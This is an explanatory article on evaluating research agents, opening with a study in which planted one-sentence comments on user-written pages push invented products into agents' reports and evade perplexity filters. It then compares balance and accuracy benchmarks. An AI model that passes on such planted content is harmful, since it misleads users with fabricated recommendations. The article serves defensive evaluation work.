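Dozens of searches protect an agent from a bad page less than dozens of independent sources would, because searches on one topic often return to the same few pages. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found this in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, after putting 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants, antivirus software and cancelling a subscription, to three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites where users write the content, mainly Reddit. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions.

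The researchers simulated adding a short comment to a frequently retrieved page. A single sentence praising an invented product or business put its name in 22% to 37% of all reports, depending on the agent. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and a stronger one might include planted names less often. Even these agents seldom recommended an invented cryptocurrency, but they readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service.

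Zhang and colleagues tested several defences. A common filter discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, because some attacks use garbled strings of words. Here the filter would be more likely to discard real comments than the planted sentences, which were more fluent. Inspecting the finished report did not work either, because a manipulated report differed from the clean report on the same question by only a sentence or two.

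Blocking all sites with user-written content stops the attack, at least on the sites the designer has listed. It also reduced one agent's sources from 12.5 to 10.2 per question. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this makes reports worse, although scores fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. They argue that the scale is insensitive to the lost material, which is mostly first-hand experience. That is plausible for a question about how to cancel a contract, where other customers may know things the company leaves off its website. For a question about drug safety, a designer may well accept the loss. User-written pages made up only 3 of 748 citations (0.4%) from OpenAI's research agent, compared with 12.1% from Google's.

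The danger is greatest where reliable evidence is scarce. When Zhang and colleagues simulated the attack on 460 questions about poorly studied supplements, one agent mentioned a nonexistent compound in 10% of its reports. After an early version of the research appeared, moderators of a Reddit forum on supplements reported real attempts of this kind.

A milder defence, which they did not test, is to require a second independent source before recommending anything that appears only in user-written text. This would have blocked an invented name that appeared on a single page. An attacker could respond by posting on several pages from different accounts, so the system would have to count separate origins rather than pages. The rule can also reduce viewpoint diversity, because it treats a lone patient who reports a side effect the same way as a lone advertiser. A designer could therefore apply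 it strictly to recommendations and, for other claims, keep the comment but tell the reader that it is one unconfirmed account.

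## Measuring accuracy and balance together

Suppose someone asks whether closing a town centre to cars raises shop sales, and 90% of the evidence, weighted by quality, indicates that it does. Three systems each write a ten-sentence answer, and the retrieved documents support every sentence. The answers differ only in how many sentences they give each view. The last column shows the Wasserstein distance between an answer's split and the 90/10 split of the evidence, counting "sales rise" as +1 and "sales fall" as −1.

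| Sentences for "sales rise" and "sales fall" | Faithfulness | Views covered | Distance from the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten and none | 100% | 1 of 2 | 0.2 |
| Five and five | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0.8 |
| Nine and one | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0 |

All three answers get the same faithfulness score. The one-sided answer loses marks on coverage, while the evenly split one gets full marks even though it creates false balance. The distance ranks the one-sided answer above the evenly split one, because leaving out a tenth of the evidence distorts it less than presenting that tenth as half. A team that worked only on coverage could therefore replace the one-sided answer with a more misleading one and record an improvement.

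None of these scores measures factual accuracy, so the nine-and-one answer would score perfectly even if the documents were wrong about shop sales.

### What each measure detects

| Measure | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: share of statements that the documents support | Invented claims | Omitted views and errors in the documents |
| Answer recall: share of the known correct answers that appear | Missing correct answers | Wrong answers given alongside the correct ones |
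| Perspective coverage: share of the listed views that appear | Omitted views | False balance, and views missing from the list |
| Distance from a target distribution | Too much or too little space for a view | A badly chosen target |
| Aggregate stance: average side taken over many answers | A general tilt | One-sided answers that cancel each other out |
| Confidence: how certain the wording is | Strong wording about a disputed claim | Whether the evidence justifies the certainty |
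| Citation support: share of citations whose source supports the statement | Misattributed claims | Omitted views and unreliable sources |

Answer recall and perspective coverage both need a list written in advance, and the distance needs a target. For a question about public opinion, the target can come from a survey. For a question of fact, someone has to judge the weight of the evidence, and two careful people may put it at 80% and 95%.

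The distance also depends on where a team measures it. Agrawal and colleagues define one distance using the retrieved documents and another using the spread of opinion a reader would infer from the answer, but they calculated only the first. The second matters because Koehler's participants misjudged expert agreement even when they had the exact figures, so an answer with the right proportions can still leave the wrong impression.

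### What existing benchmarks test

Few RAG benchmarks measure balance. Agrawal and colleagues audited 36 benchmarks dating from 2013 to 2025 and found only one, OpinioRAG, that tests opinion summaries. The two with partial coverage, BERDS and PIR, test whether a retriever finds different perspectives, but not whether it finds them in the right proportions.

Agrawal and colleagues illustrate the consequence with the question "What leadership qualities are most important for startup CEOs?" An answer that lists only traits traditionally associated with men could score very well on faithfulness, relevance and word overlap with a reference answer. These scores don't measure its omission of collaborative leadership styles.

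The audit covers only RAG benchmarks, so it leaves out tests designed mainly for language models without retrieval. Some of those tests measure the range of views in an answer, and a RAG team can use them.

### DebateQA and Perspective Diversity

*DebateQA* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,941 debatable questions, such as "Does birth order influence personality traits?" For each question, the researchers collected three to five documents from web domains they considered trustworthy, such as .edu and .gov. GPT-4 extracted the separate points of view from these documents and expanded each into a longer explanation, called a partial answer. One partial answer on birth order is that it has no lasting effect on broad personality traits, and another is that firstborns score higher on intelligence tests. Three annotators checked the whole set, and the researchers removed 767 partial answers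 that at least two annotators had rejected.

The main measure, Perspective Diversity, tests how well a small language model can predict each partial answer after reading the answer under evaluation. The small model receives that answer with the instruction "Please restate." The researchers then calculate the perplexity of each partial answer, which is low when the model finds the text easy to predict:

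perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the partial answer, and pᵢ is the probability that the small model gives to token i. The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every token has a probability of 0.1.

Perspective Diversity is the sum of these perplexities, so despite its name, a lower score is better. Suppose a question has three partial answers. An answer that includes all three might score 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, while one that omits the third might score 2 + 2 + 10 = 14.

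On 500 answers from five models, the method's rankings agreed fairly well with human rankings, with a correlation of 0.825 (1 would be perfect agreement). In the 2024 version of *DebateQA*, Xu and colleagues also tried the more obvious method of asking GPT-4o to count the viewpoints in each answer, but its correlation was only 0.398. *PERSPECTRA* (2026), a benchmark on recognising perspectives, found that language models overestimate the number of viewpoints in a text.

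Longer answers tend to score better. GPT-4o had the best score, 3.07 (lower is better), with answers averaging 434 tokens, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 4.63 with 199 tokens. The gap narrowed when the researchers asked both models for answers of the same length. These models are now old, but any model can improve its score by writing more, so a fair comparison should fix the length.

Retrieval had mixed effects when tested on 100 of the questions. With ten documents from a Google search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 4.63 to 4.12, but the small open model Qwen2 7B got worse, from 3.79 to 5.96. Restricting the search to the trusted domains improved the scores of all five models tested. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that source quality matters. But they wrote the partial answers from documents on those same domains, so some of the improvement may only reflect a closer match to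 the reference material.

The measure also rewards an answer for including false views if they are on the list. A diagram in the paper shows two views for the question "How do crop circles form?", natural phenomena and extraterrestrial visitors. An answer that left out the extraterrestrial explanation would be more accurate but would probably score worse. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a high score could lend credibility to misinformation. Their other measure, Dispute Awareness, checks whether an answer acknowledges a debate, and they add that it could encourage models to present settled facts as open. Both measures therefore suit only questions that someone has already judged to be open.

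### Asking people whether an answer represents them

A viewpoint list written by a model may not match the views people hold, so Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*. The Overton window is the range of views considered reasonable in public debate. The paper's benchmark, OvertonBench, measures how much of that range an answer covers.

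The study had 1,208 participants, chosen to be representative of the United States, and 60 questions about values and politics. Each participant took three questions. For each one, the participant wrote a short statement of their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants. An algorithm then grouped people who had voted alike. A group's view counts as covered if its members give the answer an average rating of at least 4, and

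coverage = number of views covered / number of views found

The average score was 0.39. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69.

The coverage score depends on whether larger groups count for more. On gun control, the participants fell into six groups. An answer that represents the 61% who want stricter laws and the 5% with a mixed position covers two of the six, for a score of 0.33. Weighting the groups by size doubles the score to 0.66. A team that wants to protect minority views should use the unweighted score, while one that mainly wants most readers to feel represented should use the weighted score.

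The models averaged 0.48 on the weighted score. Answers that represented only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, so the models often failed to satisfy even that group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that people who share a view may disagree about whether an answer represents it, which would make it harder for a large group to reach an average of 4.

They also compared coverage with an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and perceived neutrality. The comparison includes only seven models, so the correlation could easily be due to chance. But coverage and perceived neutrality are different in principle, because a vague centrist answer can seem neutral without representing anyone's views.

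OvertonBench excludes questions that facts could settle and does not measure whether the answers are true, so a high score would not show that a system handles a question about vaccines well.

### DeepTRACE and one-sided reports

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited public products that search the web, including deep research agents, which write long reports. They put 303 questions to nine systems and reported results as of 27 August 2025. Of the questions, 168 were about controversies from the ProCon website, and experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology contributed the other 135.

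A language model split each answer into statements and checked every statement against every source. Two of the eight scores concern citations:

citation accuracy = correct citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = correct citations / all pairs of a statement and a source that supports it

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations and four are correct, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. The sources support its statements in ten places, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. An agent that cites one source correctly and leaves everything else uncited would have perfect accuracy but poor thoroughness.

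For debate questions, the model also labelled each statement as agreeing with the question's slant, disagreeing with it or neutral. An answer is one-sided if it has no agreeing statements or no disagreeing statements. It is overconfident if it is one-sided and worded with the highest level of confidence. The table gives the results for the deep research agents, in per cent except for the last column.

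| Agent | One-sided | Overconfident | Relevant statements without support | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness | Statements per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 15.2 | 12.5 | 79.1 | 87.5 | 141.6 |
| YouChat | 63.1 | 19.6 | 74.6 | 72.3 | 83.5 | 52.7 |
| Perplexity | 63.1 | 5.6 | 97.5 | 58.0 | 9.1 | 30.1 |
| Gemini | 80.1 | 11.2 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 27.1 | 23.9 |
| Copilot | 94.8 | 0.0 | 90.2 | 62.1 | 13.2 | 36.7 |

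Copilot's results show why a team needs separate scores for balance and confidence. Its reports were almost always one-sided but never overconfident, so it hedged its wording without giving the other side. The overconfidence score also can't flag an answer that gives both sides, even if the answer states something false with complete certainty.

Some of the citation figures look unreliable. They imply that Perplexity's reports average three or four correct citations each, but only one supported relevant statement for every six reports. Both can be true only if nearly all the correct citations belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. The large differences between agents are probably real, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

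Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on what the user asked. One of DeepTRACE's questions was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A user who asks this may want the arguments against alternative energy, perhaps to prepare for a debate, and a list of those arguments answers the question. OpenAI's bias test makes an exception for users who ask for one side, but DeepTRACE does not.

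Narayanan Venkit and colleagues make a stronger case by asking GPT-5's agent two opposing questions. The agent argued mostly for a ban on bottled water when asked why it should be banned, and mostly against one when asked why it should not be. Either report could mislead a user who wanted to know whether a ban was a good idea but phrased the question badly. A short note that the report gives one side of a dispute would largely solve this, and the agent could still write the report the user requested.

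The rule is also too lenient on long reports, since a single opposing sentence among 141 is enough to pass. If each statement had an independent 1% chance of opposing the question's slant, a report as long as GPT-5's would contain at least one such statement 76% of the time, compared with 21% for a report as long as Gemini's. The rule is too strict on questions with a settled answer, where it would fail an accurate answer for omitting a claim that no good evidence supports.

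### Journalists' ratings of news answers

DeepTRACE did not check whether answers were correct, but *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) did. For this study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on five criteria, including accuracy, sourcing and context. The context criterion covers whether an answer gives a non-expert the relevant perspectives.

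Of these answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, which the EBU and BBC define as something that could materially mislead the user. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants.

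The type of question made a large difference. The table leaves out sourcing problems.

| Question | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| Is climate change getting better? | 38% |
| Where is Elon Musk from? | 14% |
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |

The death toll kept changing, so old pages could mislead the assistants. The question about Orbán requires them to separate facts from opinions. These two problems need different remedies, which a single average over all 30 questions would hide.

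Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle described "ceremonial citations", references that suggest thorough research but don't support the claims beside them. The assistants refused only 0.5% of all questions, including the additional ones that broadcasters chose. Counting only the errors in answers doesn't measure whether an assistant should have answered at all.

The study measures accuracy and sourcing better than it measures viewpoint diversity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's content where possible, so an assistant that followed the instruction would draw on a narrow range of sources. The broadcasters also have a stake in the results, since AI answers compete with their news services. In repeated tests by the BBC alone, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. The companies have since replaced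 the models, so neither this study nor DeepTRACE describes their current products.

### How reliable the judges are

Most of these measures use a language model as the judge, and researchers usually validate it by comparing its ratings with people's. In DeepTRACE, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 for confidence and 0.62 for whether a source supports a statement, with 100 examples of each. They report no correlation for the labels that determine whether an answer is one-sided, although their finding about one-sided answers is their most striking result.

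A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's ratings and still be too high or too low. Suppose a judge rates every answer one point higher than people do. The correlation is 1, but under OvertonBench's threshold of 4, every view people rated 3 would wrongly count as covered.

Accuracy can also mislead when most answers belong in one category. In *DebateQA*, most answers acknowledged the debate. Xu and colleagues report in the 2024 version that when the small model Qwen2 1.5B judged whether answers did this, it agreed with people on 74% of them. Its Matthews correlation, however, was only 0.09 (0 is guessing and 1 is perfect judgement). Phi-3 medium reached 80% agreement and a correlation of 0.45. Khatri and colleagues found the same problem with the judges of the CONFLICTS benchmark.

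Scores can also change with the judging model while the ranking stays the same. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) evaluated one system with two models that check whether a text implies a given view. The system scored 31.4 with one and 60.3 with the other, but it ranked below the paper's own method both times. A team can therefore use such a judge to compare two versions of a system, but a score of 60 doesn't necessarily mean that the answers cover 60% of views.

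*VITAL* (2025), a benchmark of health questions, describes a bias towards long answers in this kind of judge. The judge checks one sentence at a time, so each additional sentence is another chance to match a view, which puts answers that combine several arguments in one sentence at a disadvantage. According to *PERSPECTRA*, concessions also cause errors. In an invented example, "The closure hurt a few shops, but it was worth it" supports the closure, although a judge might count it as an argument against it.

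People disagree about how finely to divide the viewpoints on a question, as well as about individual ratings. ProCon presents two sides on gun control, while OvertonBench found six groups. An answer that gives one argument for stricter laws and one against would pass DeepTRACE's test for balance, but might satisfy only two of the six groups.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a benchmark can measure coverage only of the views that its collection method captures. It recommends recording which people judged each view to be reasonable. *DebateQA* takes its views from institutional web pages, which Xu and colleagues expect to underrepresent marginalised and non-Western positions. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) takes them from natural crowd discussions, and OvertonBench takes them from Americans' votes.

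Automated judges can reduce the cost of human evaluation but can't yet replace human raters. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict each participant's ratings, and the resulting scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the human scores. But the judge's prompt included the participant's own statement and their ratings of other answers. The judge was therefore extending existing human data to new answers, and a new question would require new participants.

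### A test procedure

A team could combine these measures in a procedure with six steps.

1. **Collect questions of each type.** With 100 questions per type, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. With 25 questions, the margin is about 20 points. Before seeing any answers, at least two people should write down the correct answer or the views that a good answer would include, with a rough weight for each. If they can't agree on the weight, the team should record a range and accept any answer within it.

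2. **Test the retriever and the generator separately.** The team first checks whether the retriever finds the listed answers and views. It then gives the generator a fixed set of documents, so that a change in the answer can't come from a change in the search results. A final run with live search shows how the whole system performs.

3. **Report each score on its own.** An answer with 100% faithfulness and 50% coverage has the same average as one with 75% for both, although a quarter of the statements in the latter have no support. The team should set a minimum for each score in advance and reject any change to the system that takes a score below it. Answers should have a fixed length, so that a longer answer doesn't pass for a more balanced one.

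4. **Reverse the wording.** "Should the town close its centre to cars?" and "Should the town keep its centre open to cars?" ask about the same choice, so the answers should contain the same arguments in similar proportions. If 70% of the argumentative sentences favour closure in one answer and 30% in the other, the wording has moved the balance by 40 points. The team should test "Why should the town close its centre?" separately, because that user has asked for one side. It should also add the user's opinion to some questions, since *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once they know what the user believes.

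5. **Change the mix of documents.** The right response depends on the type of question:

| Type of question | Most important scores | Change to the documents | Desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Accuracy, confidence | Add two pages with a fringe claim | Same answer, stated as confidently |
| Outdated information | Accuracy | Add five old pages | Still the current figure |
| Complementary information | Answer recall | Add copies of the document for one answer | Both answers remain |
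| Open research question | Distance from the weight of evidence, confidence | Replace a large trial with a small one | Less confidence in that trial's result |
| Question of values | Coverage, aggregate stance | Change three documents per side to five and one | Both views remain, with no new tilt |
| Misinformation | Accuracy, citation support | Add copies of the false page | Same correct answer |
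| Insufficient evidence | Share of correct refusals | Remove the only document with the answer | The system explains that it can't answer |

6. **Check the judge.** Two people should rate a sample of at least 100 answers without seeing the judge's ratings. The team can then compare the judge's agreement with each person to the agreement between the two people, using a statistic such as kappa. The sample should include answers with deliberate faults, such as the ten-and-none and five-and-five answers on shop sales, to test whether the judge catches them. The team should repeat this check whenever it changes the judging model or its prompt, and score the old and new versions of the system with the same judge.
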